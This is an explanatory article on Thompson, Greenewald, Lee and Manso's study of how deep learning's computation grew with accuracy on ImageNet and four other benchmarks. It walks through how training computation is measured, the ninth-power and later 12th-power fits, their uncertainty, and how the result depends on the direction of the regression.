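# Thompson et al.'s 2020 Study of Computing Power and Accuracy in Deep Learning

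## The 2020 study and the terms needed to follow it

Deep learning is the kind of machine learning behind most current systems for recognising images, translating text and answering questions. It uses neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a parameter. A network learns its task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and slightly adjusts the parameters, repeating this many times until the outputs are mostly right. Training consists almost entirely of arithmetic.

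In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020), Thompson, Greenewald and two colleagues tried to estimate how much more computation each gain in accuracy had required. They drew on 1,058 research papers covering five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects in images, answering questions about a text, picking out names in a text, and translating. They concluded that progress on all five had depended on rapidly growing computation, and that continuing the same way would soon become unaffordable. For image classification, they found that computation had grown as about the ninth power of performance.

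### The authors and their question

Neil Thompson worked at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research group that helped fund the study. The Korean government also provided funding. Kristjan Greenewald was at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and Keeheon Lee was at Yonsei University in Seoul. Gabriel Manso was a software engineering student at the University of Brasília.

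Their question was partly economic. Neural networks have always needed a lot of computing power; Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the first one, complained about it in 1960. According to Thompson and colleagues, hardware improved over decades by a factor of roughly 50,000, and networks grew in proportion. The cost of running a network stayed roughly level during that time because computing power per dollar rose about as fast as computing power per chip.

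That changed after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won the main image recognition contest. AlexNet ran on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the move to such chips had by then made training about 35 times faster. From 2012 to 2019, however, the computing power used by the leading systems grew about tenfold every year, far more than better chips could supply. Developers made up the difference by running more chips for longer. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs. In 2019, an image classifier called Noisy Student trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips. Adding machines and hours raises cost about as fast as computation, so it matters a good deal how much computation the next improvement will need.

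The study's conclusion has one part about the past and one about the future, and they need different evidence. The part about the past rests on published results, in which models that used more computation tended to make fewer errors. This is an association across other people's papers, and Thompson and his three colleagues ran no training experiments of their own to test it. The part about the future is conditional on research continuing "along current lines". Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the costs they projected. They expected researchers either to find methods that needed less computation or to see progress stall. MIT CSAIL's *The computational limits of deep learning*, an undated summary on the laboratory's website, is blunter, stating that deep learning "is reaching its computational limits". A later system that achieved a very low error rate with little computation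 would not refute the finding about the past. It might mean that researchers had changed methods, as the study urged.

### Publication history

The paper first appeared on 10 July 2020 as a preprint, meaning that its authors posted it online before a journal had reviewed it. That year the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also published a research brief by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) with the same title, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which summarizes the preprint in a few pages and adds no new data.

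A wider audience met the argument in October 2021, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. There Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, discussed only image classification in any detail. They also restated the ninth power in plainer terms: to halve the error rate, expect to need more than 500 times the computing resources. (Two to the ninth power is 512.)

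On 27 July 2022, Thompson and his three co-authors posted a heavily revised version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They had gathered 1,527 papers and extended the search to face detection, image generation and body pose estimation. Too few papers in these areas reported their computation. This was also still true of speech recognition, which they had examined for the 2020 version, so the analysis stayed with the original five tasks. The exponents still changed, and the revision added a long comparison with other researchers' work on how accuracy grows with computation. Because both versions have the same title, a citation needs to give the year, 2020 or 2022, to show which set of numbers it refers to.

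Some reference lists give the paper a third date, 2023, and place it at the ninth Computing within Limits workshop. Nylund, Husom and Prillard (2026), in *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS*, trace the workshop series back to 2015 and describe a community that questions endless growth and prepares for scarcity, so the paper would have suited it. The ninth workshop took place online on 14 and 15 June 2023. RIPE Labs' *Computing within Limits 2023*, written for people who run internet networks, covers a handful of the workshop's papers and does not mention this one. The listing is plausible but unconfirmed. Manso continued to present the work, giving a talk on it as a first-year doctoral student at MIT, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024), an American body that promotes computing research.

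### Computation, benchmarks and error

Computation here means the total number of operations used to train a model. Unlike training time or dollar cost, this total does not depend on the speed or price of the hardware. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A gigaflop is a billion of these. Many papers count "multiply-adds" instead. Each contains one multiplication and one addition, so Thompson and colleagues converted it to two FLOP in the 2022 version, and a reader who misses the conversion will be off by a factor of two. FLOPS with a capital S usually means FLOP *per second*, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total computation.

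Accuracy needs a common yardstick too. A benchmark is a public set of test items with known answers and a fixed rule for scoring. Different teams train their systems however they like, run them on the same items and publish the scores. The study relies on five:

- ImageNet tests whether a system can name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories.
- MS COCO tests whether a system can find the objects in a picture of an everyday scene, label each one and draw a box around it.
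- SQuAD 1.1 tests whether a system can answer a question about a passage from Wikipedia by picking out the right words from the passage.
- CoNLL 2003 tests whether a system can mark the names in news text and sort them into people, places, organisations and others.
- WMT 2014 tests translation, in this study from English into French and from English into German.

The error rate is the share of test items that a model gets wrong. On ImageNet, it is the share of images for which the model's first-choice label is wrong, called the top-1 error. The best ImageNet model in the 2022 version, CoCa, labelled 91% of images correctly, so its error rate was 9%.

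For the other benchmarks, the study's "error" is the shortfall from a perfect score, which doesn't always match the plain meaning of the word. SQuAD's score is the percentage of answers that exactly match one given by a human, so a score of 90.6 leaves an error of 9.4%. MS COCO and CoNLL 2003 use composite scores that penalise a system both for what it misses and for what it wrongly reports, so the shortfall from 100 is not literally a share of items. The usual score for translation on WMT 2014, called BLEU, only measures how closely the system's wording resembles a human translator's, though a sentence has many good translations. This is hard to square with the 2022 version, in which Thompson and colleagues explain that they kept to benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers so that error rates would be precise.

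The study defines performance as one divided by the error rate, so an error rate of 20% gives a performance of 5 and an error rate of 10% gives a performance of 10. Halving the error rate always doubles performance. Going from 80% to 90% of images correct therefore counts as the same amount of progress as going from 99% to 99.5%, even though the first improvement fixes ten images in every hundred and the second fixes one in every two hundred. This definition makes more sense for someone who cares about failures than for someone who cares about the number of extra images labelled correctly, because each improvement halves the failures. It also means that performance can keep doubling long after the percentage of correct answers has almost stopped rising.

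### From a straight line to an exponent

Thompson and colleagues assume that computation grows as a fixed power of performance. Such a relationship is called a power law, and they also call it polynomial. Written out, with *C* for computation, *P* for performance and *k* for a constant that sets the scale,

$$C = k\,P^{a}.$$

The exponent is *a*. Thompson et al. write such a result as O(Performance⁹), a notation that drops the constant and keeps only the rate of growth.

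As a hypothetical example, suppose the exponent is 10 and a first model reaches a 40% error rate with one unit of computation. Each doubling of performance then requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computation.

| Error rate | Performance | Computation (units) | Logarithm of error | Logarithm of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 1,024 | −0.70 | 3.01 |
| 10% | 10 | about 1 million | −1.00 | 6.02 |
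| 5% | 20 | about 1 billion | −1.30 | 9.03 |

Plotting these four points on ordinary axes is useless, because the first three sit on top of one another at the left edge and the fourth is far to the right. The last two columns therefore give logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so multiplying a number by ten adds one to its logarithm. From each row to the next, the logarithm of computation rises by 3.01 and the logarithm of the error falls by 0.30, so the points plotted from these columns lie on a straight line.

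The slope of that line is the fall in the logarithm of the error for each unit rise in the logarithm of computation: 0.30 divided by 3.01, or 0.1. The exponent is one divided by the slope, which brings back the 10 we started with. The algebra is short. Taking logarithms of the power law, and remembering that performance is one over the error *E*, gives

$$\log E = \frac{\log k}{a} - \frac{1}{a}\log C.$$

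The minus sign means only that errors fall as computation rises. The study reports slopes with the minus sign, but the size of the slope determines the exponent.

Taking the reciprocal of the slope magnifies small mistakes in it. If the true slope in the example were 0.11 instead of 0.10, the exponent would be about 9.1, and halving the error would take about 550 times the computation. If the slope were 0.09, the exponent would be about 11.1, and halving the error would take about 2,200 times the computation. A difference of 0.02 in the slope, which is hard to see on a graph, therefore changes the computation needed for the same improvement fourfold.

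According to Thompson and colleagues, the 2018 model NASNet-A had half of AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase; the rest came from using more processors or running them longer. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, these two models on their own give a rough exponent of about 10. But a line through two points always fits perfectly, and a different choice of models would have given a different exponent. Estimating the exponent for the field requires fitting a line to many models from many teams.

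### The steps of the estimate

A curve through results that many different teams have published is an across-paper estimate. Getting from a pile of papers to a statement about future costs took Thompson and colleagues several steps:

1. Collect the published results and work out how much computation each model used, which many papers do not report.
2. Fit a curve to the ImageNet results. This includes testing the power law against a rival, the exponential form, in which each equal cut in the error rate multiplies computation by the same factor.
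3. Repeat the fit on the other four tasks, with much less data.
4. Compare the exponent with the lowest one that statistical theory allows.
5. Compare it with single-family experiments, in which one team trains the same kind of model at many sizes and measures the result. The detailed comparison came with the 2022 version.
6. Separate the effect of computing power from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same performance with less computation.
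7. Extend the curve to error rates that no model had yet reached, and convert the computation into dollars and carbon emissions.

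## Collecting results and measuring the computation behind them

Thompson and colleagues found most of their papers on arXiv, an open-access preprint archive. They searched it for the names of tasks and benchmarks, then read the papers manually. From each paper they tried to record the benchmark, the model's name and score, the number of operations, the number of parameters, the type of chip used, the number of chips, and how long they ran. They also noted the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training examples. If a paper named a chip but not its speed, they got the speed from the chip's maker or a public source such as Wikipedia.

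To catch mistakes, Thompson and his colleagues checked their entries against Papers with Code, a website where authors posted their papers, code and scores. They took each paper's date from its arXiv identifier, which begins with the year and month of the first submission. That date can be too early for the reported results, because a preprint keeps its identifier when its authors replace it with a version that has better results.

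### How few papers were usable

A model can enter the analysis only if its authors gave both a score and enough information to work out the computation, and most did not. The table shows the models that remained for the benchmarks on which Thompson and colleagues ran at least one fit.

| Benchmark | Version | Papers found | Models | With operation counts | With hardware burden | Models used in the fits |
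|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2020 | 127 | 166 | 62 | 43 | 51 (operations), 13 (hardware) |
| ImageNet | 2022 | 309 | 208 | 80 | 36 | 80 (operations), 104 (hardware) |
| MS COCO | 2020 | 210 | 95 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| MS COCO | 2022 | 277 | 116 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2020 | 141 | 60 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2022 | 147 | 41 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2020 | 227 | 40 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
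| CoNLL 2003 | 2022 | 247 | 54 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 2020 | 184 | 33 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 2022 | 96 | 42 | 0 | 14 | none |

The study covers 1,058 papers, but its best-known result, the ninth power, is based on 51 models. The papers on speech recognition and on CIFAR, a pair of benchmarks made of tiny images, did not contribute to any fit.

The larger 2022 search had much the same problem. Thompson and colleagues could calculate the hardware burden for 114 of its 785 models and the total operations for 91. Eleven models appear in both groups, so 194 models, or about a quarter, have at least one usable figure. More than half of those 194 are ImageNet models.

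In the 2020 version, the ImageNet fits used only 51 of the 62 models with operation counts and only 13 of the 43 with a hardware burden. Thompson and colleagues give no reason, and on the other four benchmarks they included every model with a hardware burden. On MS COCO, the number of models with a hardware burden fell from 33 in the 2020 version to 13 in the 2022 version, even though the search had found 67 more papers. At least 20 of the earlier models must have been dropped. One possible cause is that the 2022 definition of hardware burden includes pretraining, the preliminary training of a network on other data, and many object detection papers start from a network that somebody else has pretrained. Because the two versions differ in which models they include as well as in the years they cover, a change in an exponent between them may come from the change in selection.

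### Operations per pass and total operations

For the main ImageNet fit of 2020, Thompson and colleagues measured each model by its operations per pass, the arithmetic needed to run one image through the network once. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives rules for working this out from a description of the network. Most ImageNet models of the period consisted largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. For one such layer,

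$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{2K^2CDHW}{S^2}, \qquad \text{parameters} \approx K^2CD.$$

Here the layer has *D* filters, each *K* × *K* pixels, which move *S* pixels at a time. Its input is *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, with *C* values for each pixel (three in a colour photograph, often hundreds in deeper layers). Adding up the operations in every layer gives the network's operations per pass.

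Some papers gave the number of parameters but not the number of operations. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues estimated the missing operation counts by fitting a line through the models for which they knew both numbers. This is risky because the number of operations per parameter varies. The two formulas show that a convolutional layer performs 2*HW*/*S*² operations for each parameter, since it reuses its parameters at every position in the image. With *S* equal to 1, that comes to 6,272 operations per parameter on an input of 56 by 56 pixels, and 98 on an input of 7 by 7. Whole networks differ from one another by much less than this because they mix large and small layers, but the line will still give poor estimates for any network with unusual proportions.

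A more serious problem is that operations per pass measures the size of the network but not how long it was trained. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the computation behind well-known AI systems, the image classifier VGG needs 16 billion multiply-adds for each image, while a large version of ResNet, another image classifier, needs 11.4 billion. But OpenAI counted 128 epochs of training for ResNet and 74 for VGG, so ResNet used more computation in total, about 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 8.5 × 10¹⁸ for VGG.

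Extra training data can make the gap far wider. Suppose a team trains a network for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, processing 108 million images in all. A second team first pretrains the same network on a billion other images of the same size, then trains it on ImageNet in the same way. The second team uses about ten times as much computation and probably gets a lower error rate, but both teams report the same number of operations per pass.

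Thompson and colleagues dealt with this in the 2022 version by switching to the total for the whole of training, which they call network operations:

$$\text{total operations} = \sum_i \text{epochs}_i \times \text{FLOP per pass}_i \times \text{passes per epoch}_i.$$

The sum covers pretraining, the main training, and fine-tuning, which is a final round of adjustment to the task. Unlike the old measure, the formula works only for papers that report the length of training as well as the network's design. The change of measure also means that the main ImageNet exponents of 2020 and 2022 describe different quantities, with the 2020 exponent relating performance to the size of the network and the 2022 exponent relating it to the computation used in training.

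One detail matters to anybody who wants to reuse the formula. Training involves a forward pass, which produces an answer, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. In the backward pass, most layers do two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, one for their own parameters and one to send the error back to the layer before. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the forward-pass operations by three:

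$$\text{training computation} \approx 3 \times \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times \text{epochs} \times \text{examples}.$$

The papers that Thompson and colleagues collected usually report the computation for the forward pass alone. Omitting the factor of three would make every total too low by the same proportion, which would shift the points sideways on the graph without changing the slope. But a reader who wants the actual number of FLOP for one model needs to include the factor.

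### Hardware burden, and AlexNet worked by hand

Outside image classification, few papers describe training in enough detail for anyone to count operations. More of them mention the machines. Thompson and colleagues therefore used a second measure, hardware burden:

$$\text{hardware burden} = \text{processors} \times \text{rated speed} \times \text{training time}.$$

The 2022 version also adds this up over pretraining, training and fine-tuning. The result is the number of operations the chips could have done in that time, which is more than they actually did.

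AlexNet is a good test, because enough information survives to measure it both ways. Its two graphics processors were GTX 580s, and OpenAI puts the rated speed of that chip at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Five and a half days of training is 475,200 seconds, so the hardware burden is

$$2 \times (1.58 \times 10^{12}) \times 475{,}200 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

To count the operations instead, OpenAI starts from 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, or 1.5 billion FLOP. It multiplies by three for the forward and backward passes, by 1.2 million images, and by 90 epochs:

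$$(1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times 3 \times (1.2 \times 10^{6}) \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

OpenAI's own answer is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably because it rounded the inputs before printing them. Either way, the hardware burden is about three times the actual amount of arithmetic, because the two processors ran at a little under a third of their rated speed.

Chips normally run below their rated speed, because the manufacturer's rating assumes that every part of the chip is busy all the time. Epoch AI explains that chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and that not every calculation divides neatly among the parts of a processor. The share of the rated speed that a training run achieves is called its utilisation. Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30% to 75% for image networks on single processors, and cites figures of 25% to 62% for large language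 models.

When OpenAI has to estimate from hardware, it multiplies by an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet this gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, very close to the direct count. Epoch AI tried both methods on several models, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It recommends counting operations where possible, because utilisation is hard to guess, and using both methods as a check.

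Thompson and colleagues did not correct for utilisation. If every team had achieved the same 33%, this would not affect the exponent, because every estimate would be off by the same factor. But utilisation varies, and it tends to be lower when a large model is spread over many chips, because some sit idle until others finish. Hardware burden then overstates the computation of large models more than that of small ones. Careful engineering can counter this, so the size of the distortion is hard to know.

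Most chips have several rated speeds. A chip works faster when it stores each number in 16 bits than when it uses 32, and few papers report the format. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues used the 32-bit speed throughout. This is reasonable for early papers, since Epoch AI found that work before 2019 rarely used 16 bits. But the difference in speed was already large by then. For chips that appeared in papers from 2018, Epoch AI gives an average of 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second in the 32-bit format and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ in the 16-bit format, nearly twelve times as fast. Using the 32-bit speed can therefore understate the computation in a recent, well-engineered training run, while ignoring utilisation overstates it. The two errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel evenly across models.

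A threefold error is about half a unit on a base-10 logarithmic axis. This is too small to hide the trend between AlexNet and NASNet-A, which are more than three units apart, but it matters more where all the models lie close together. Random errors in measuring computation also tend to flatten the fitted line, which makes the estimated exponent too high.

### The two measures mixed together in 2022

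In the 2022 table, only 36 ImageNet models have a hardware burden, but the hardware-burden fit for ImageNet uses 104 models. The fit probably also includes the 80 models with operation counts. Adding these to the 36 and subtracting the 11 that have both gives 105, one more than the fit uses. For MS COCO, the corresponding counts, 13 and 7, add up to the 20 models in the fit.

Thompson and colleagues confirm this in their supplement. They fitted a line relating total operations to hardware burden, and used it to estimate hardware burden for models that had only an operation count. The line fits well, accounting for 84% of the variation in the models used to fit it. But it was fitted to at most 11 ImageNet models, the only ones with both figures, and they used it to estimate about two thirds of the points in the ImageNet fit. They applied the same line to the seven MS COCO models because none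 of those had both figures, so they could not fit a separate line.

Here the ImageNet fit for hardware burden consists mostly of models from the operations fit, with their operation counts rescaled. Some agreement between the two fits is therefore built in, so similar exponents are weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were separate. The 2020 version kept the two measures separate, but its hardware-burden fit included only 13 ImageNet models, so it was also a weak check.

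### Which results get into the data

About three quarters of the models in the 2022 collection have no usable computation figure, and these models may differ from the rest. That would not necessarily bias a fitted line. If the only difference were that teams with large models reported their computation more often than teams with small ones, more points would fall at one end of the line, but the line could still be in the right place.

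Missing reports could bias the fitted line if reporting depends on how good a model is for its size, which is plausible. A team that has built a small, efficient network has a strong reason to publish its operation count, while a team with a small and mediocre network has little reason to. The small models in the data would then have unusually low error rates, which would raise performance at the low-computation end of the line, flatten it and inflate the exponent. Selection among large models could have the opposite effect if teams published results that took a lot of computation only when they beat the record. We can't tell from the counts alone which effect is stronger. A direct test would be to ask researchers for the figures missing from a random sample of papers. OpenAI confirmed most of its estimates with the people who had trained the models.

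Ten models from one paper provide less information about the field than ten from different teams, because models from one team usually share code and training methods. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) extended the 2020 data to 124 ImageNet models, taking at most the three best from any paper. They also left out later re-implementations of older models, because they found the reported scores unreliable and because a re-implementation can benefit from newer software without its authors realising it.

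### What counts as training

Even a team with perfect records has to decide where training begins. Pretraining is the easier case because the final model depends on it, and both Epoch AI and the 2022 version of the study count it. The 2020 version's main measure for ImageNet, operations per pass, cannot include pretraining.

Computation is harder to measure for architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs, training each at least briefly, and keeps the best. For one early search, OpenAI counted 12,800 networks, each trained for 50 epochs, and put the total at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a single network of average size would take 1/12,800 of that. The published model could therefore be plotted at either of two points, depending on whether the whole search is counted. These points are about four units apart on a base-10 logarithmic axis, a far larger difference than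 any error from utilisation.

Researchers differ in how they treat the computation used to search for a model's architecture. Thompson and colleagues include it in their 2022 calculations, reasoning that the search is part of the initial computation for training even if it reduces the computation needed to run the finished model. Epoch AI advises against counting the trial runs developers make while choosing a design. It argues that reproducing the model requires only the final training, and that few teams report how much computation their earlier attempts used. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded models that used architecture search because they expected them to scale differently from the rest.

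Whether to count the search depends on the question. An estimate of the computation needed to train a known design again should leave it out, but an estimate of the computation needed to reach a new level of accuracy should include it, along with the failed attempts of human designers, which hardly anyone records. Thompson and colleagues were asking something closer to the second question, so counting the search makes sense, but their method then counts automated trial and error and leaves out the manual kind.

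## Fitting the curve for ImageNet

For their main fit in 2020, Thompson and colleagues had 51 ImageNet models, each with an error rate and a number of operations per pass. They took logarithms of both and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Computation was on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical one, so a point's vertical distance is the gap between a model's actual error and the error the line gives for that much computation. The line was

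$$\log_{10} E = -0.51 - 0.11\,\log_{10} C.$$

*E* is the error rate as a fraction, and *C* is operations per pass, plotted as a multiple of AlexNet's. On this line, a tenfold increase in operations per pass multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.11), or about 0.78. An error rate of 20% would fall to about 15.5%.

### The ninth power and its margin of error

One divided by 0.11 is 9.1, which Thompson and his co-authors round to 9. Halving the error therefore multiplies computation by 2⁹, or 512, which is the source of the "more than 500 times" figure in *IEEE Spectrum*. Cutting the error rate by only a tenth, say from 20% to 18%, would take 2.6 times the computation.

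The standard error of the slope is 0.02, which estimates how much the slope would typically vary across other samples of 51 models from the same source. Thompson and colleagues use it to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. The slope's own interval is symmetric, running from about 0.07 to 0.14, but the exponent's is lopsided because taking reciprocals stretches the end where the slope is small. Halving the error would take 128 times the computation if the exponent is 7 and about 15,000 times if it is 13.9.

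People who quote the 500-fold figure rarely give that range. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Thompson and colleagues wrote that requirements had scaled with "at least the ninth power", although 9 is the central estimate and the interval goes down to 7. InfoQ's *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden*, a news item for software developers, repeated the factor of 500 but defined the computational burden as processors times computation rate times time. That is the hardware burden, whereas the ninth power came from operations per pass. The 2020 study's exponent for hardware burden on ImageNet was about 14, from a slope of 0.07 fitted to only 13 models. Thompson and colleagues give no interval for it, but their other published statistics imply one of roughly 8 to 50. The two exponents therefore don't contradict each other, but the one for hardware burden is too imprecise to be much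 use.

The main slope is about six times its standard error, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for the association, but this does not establish that the exponent is close to 9. The calculation also treats the 51 models as independent, but models from the same team are not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval suggests.

The line accounts for 43% of the variation in log error (R-squared = 0.43). Where it predicts an error rate of 20%, about two thirds of models should fall between 16% and 25%. Moving along the line from 20% to 16% would take about eight times as many operations per pass, so networks that use the same number of operations typically differ in error by roughly as much as the line predicts for an eightfold change in operations.

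### The 2022 refit

In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues analyzed 80 models and measured the total operations used in training. They found a slope of 0.082 with a standard error of 0.006. R-squared rose to 0.71, and the typical scatter about the line fell by half. The exponent in their regression table is 12.1, with an interval of 10.6 to 14.1.

The exponent in their text is 12.5 rather than the table's 12.1 because the slope is rounded there to 0.08, and one divided by 0.08 is 12.5. This rounding matters because the computation needed to halve the error is two raised to that exponent. With 12.5, halving the error takes about 5,800 times the computation, which the text gives as more than 5,000 times. With 12.1, it takes about 4,400 times. Rounding away two thousandths of the slope therefore raises the estimate by about a third, so the table's exponent is the better one to use.

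| ImageNet fit | Models | Slope | R-squared | Exponent | 95% interval | Computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, operations per pass | 51 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 9 | 7 to 13.9 | 512 times |
| 2020, hardware burden | 13 | 0.07 | 0.45 | about 14 | not published | about 16,000 times |
| 2022, total operations | 80 | 0.082 | 0.71 | 12.1 | 10.6 to 14.1 | about 4,400 times |
| 2022, hardware burden | 104 | 0.093 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 9.5 to 12.3 | about 1,800 times |

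Raising the exponent from 9 to 12.1 means that halving the error takes more than eight times as much computation, yet the two intervals overlap over most of their length. The change of measure could explain some of the rise. If teams with large networks also tended to train them for longer and on more data, then a tenfold increase in operations per pass came with a more than tenfold increase in total operations, and the same fall in error would appear to need a larger increase in computation when measured by the total. The two versions also include different models, so it isn't possible to say how much of the rise comes from the change of measure.

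### Power law or exponential form

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of error rate and computation assumes a power law. To test that assumption, Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential form, in which the error rate itself changes linearly with the logarithm of computation. In the 2020 analysis, the error rate fell by 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in operations per pass, with an R-squared of 0.36, compared with 0.43 for the power law. In the 2022 analysis, it fell by 3.3 points for each tenfold increase in total operations, with an R-squared of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the power law.

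Thompson et al. kept the power law because it had a higher R-squared than the exponential form. That is a reasonable tie-breaker but not a strong test, since one R-squared measures the share of variation explained in log error and the other in error. Comparing the typical miss in the same units is fairer, and it shows very little difference between the two. Around an error rate of 20%, the 2022 power law typically misses by 2 to 2.5 percentage points, and the exponential form by 2.5.

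The forms agree closely where most of the data are and separate beyond that. These error rates come from putting the published 2022 coefficients into each formula:

| Computation relative to AlexNet | Power law | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| 1 million | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 6.3% | 0.0% |

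The last row shows why the exponential form can't be right everywhere. It reaches zero error at a finite amount of computation and gives negative error rates after that. The power law is more sensible in this respect because it never reaches zero, but its good fit in the middle of the data doesn't prove that it holds at the far end.

There is a trap here for anyone reusing the study, because Thompson and colleagues use "exponential" for two different formulas. The one in the table above makes the *error rate* fall by equal steps. The formula behind their exponential cost projections makes *performance*, one over the error rate, rise by equal steps. Suppose that going from a 20% error rate to 10% takes 1,000 times the computation. Going on from 10% to 5% would then take:

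- another 1,000 times under the power law;
- about 32 times if equal cuts in the error rate cost the same factor, because the cut is half as large;
- a million times if equal rises in performance cost the same factor, because performance now has to rise by 10 instead of 5.

At low error rates, one exponential form is therefore more optimistic than the power law and the other is far more pessimistic. Both versions describe the main ImageNet test as testing whether computation grows exponentially with performance, but the coefficients in both tables are from the error-rate formula. Neither version tabulates a fit of the pessimistic formula to the main ImageNet data. The 2020 supplement has such a fit for the 13 models with a hardware burden, where the pessimistic formula fits slightly better than the power law, with an R-squared of 0.48 against 0.45. (The headings of those two tables, "Error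 rate" and "1 / Error rate", appear to be swapped.) Thirteen models are too few to settle the matter, and Thompson and colleagues call exponential growth plausible.

### The most efficient models

An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the points. A line along the lower edge, where models have the lowest error for their computation, may better show what the best methods can do. Thompson and colleagues estimated one by quantile regression at the 10% level, which fits a line with about a tenth of the models below it. The method minimises the total distance from the points to the line, counting distance below the line nine times as heavily as distance above it.

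In 2020 the quantile regression gave an exponent of 11, which Thompson et al. took as evidence of an even greater dependence on computation. But this is weak evidence that the best models behave differently from the rest, because 11 is well inside the interval of 7 to 13.9 around the main estimate, and a tenth of 51 models is about five. In 2022 the quantile exponent was 11.9, with an interval of 10.6 to 13.5, almost the same as the 12.1 for all models.

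The 2022 lines are nearly parallel, but at AlexNet's level of computation the lower one gives an error rate of 21.1%, against 23.5% for the ordinary line. Closing that gap along the ordinary line would take nearly four times as much computation. An efficient method therefore reduced the computation needed by a useful fixed factor but did not noticeably change how fast it grew as error rates fell.

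If the data understate a model's computation, the model looks more efficient than it is and is more likely to fall on the lower edge. Quantile regression does not correct for this.

### Regressing computation on error

Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their ImageNet analysis and its checks "paint a strongly coherent picture". Those checks all estimate error from computation, whereas the headline statement is about the computation needed to reach a target error rate. The two directions would give the same result if the points lay exactly on a line, but they give very different results when the points are scattered.

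Some models reach especially low error rates by using a lot of computation, and others by having unusually good methods for their size. As a group, their computation is therefore less extreme than their error rates. A line fitted to estimate computation from error reflects this, so it gives a smaller exponent than inverting the original line, which estimates error from computation.

Let *r* be the correlation between the two logarithms, and let *s* stand for the spread (the standard deviation) of each. Ignoring minus signs, the slopes of the two regressions are

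$$b_{E|C} = r\,\frac{s_E}{s_C}, \qquad b_{C|E} = r\,\frac{s_C}{s_E}.$$

Multiplying them together gives *r*², which is R-squared. The slope of the second regression is itself an exponent, because it is the rise in log computation for each unit fall in log error. It follows that

$$a_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{R^2}{b_{E|C}}.$$

The published figures are enough for this calculation, though neither version of the paper includes it. The reverse exponent is 0.43 divided by 0.11, or about 3.9, for 2020, and 0.712 divided by 0.082, or about 8.7, for 2022. A symmetric method, the standard major axis, treats neither variable as the one to be estimated and uses only the ratio of their spreads. Its exponent is the square root of R-squared, divided by the published slope.

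| Method | 2020 exponent | Halving the error, 2020 | 2022 exponent | Halving the error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error regressed on computation (published) | 9 | 512 times | 12.1 | about 4,400 times |
| Standard major axis | 6.0 | about 60 times | 10.3 | about 1,250 times |
| Computation regressed on error | 3.9 | about 15 times | 8.7 | about 410 times |

The same data therefore give either 512 or 15 for the study's most quoted number, depending on the direction of the fit. The 2020 reverse exponent is even slightly below 4, which Thompson and his co-authors regard as the theoretical minimum. The published confidence intervals don't reflect this difference, because they allow for a different sample of models but not for a different direction. Reverse intervals calculated in the same way run from about 2.6 to 5.2 for 2020 and from about 7.4 to 9.9 for 2022, and neither overlaps its published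 counterpart. The two directions differ much less in 2022 because the points lie closer to the line.

Astronomers have long argued about this, since they also fit power laws to scattered and imperfectly measured objects. Andreon and Hurn's *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (2012) distinguishes predicting a value that somebody will observe from finding the relation between the true values, two aims that are easy to confuse. A line that predicts well can still look too shallow as a description of the overall trend. Biologists face the same choice when they relate organ size to body size. *Intraspecific body size variation and allometry of genitalia in the orb-web spider* concludes from that literature that no fitting method is correct for every purpose. Ordinary regression suits cases where the horizontal variable causes changes in the vertical one and other factors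 add scatter, but it underestimates the slope if the horizontal variable is itself noisy.

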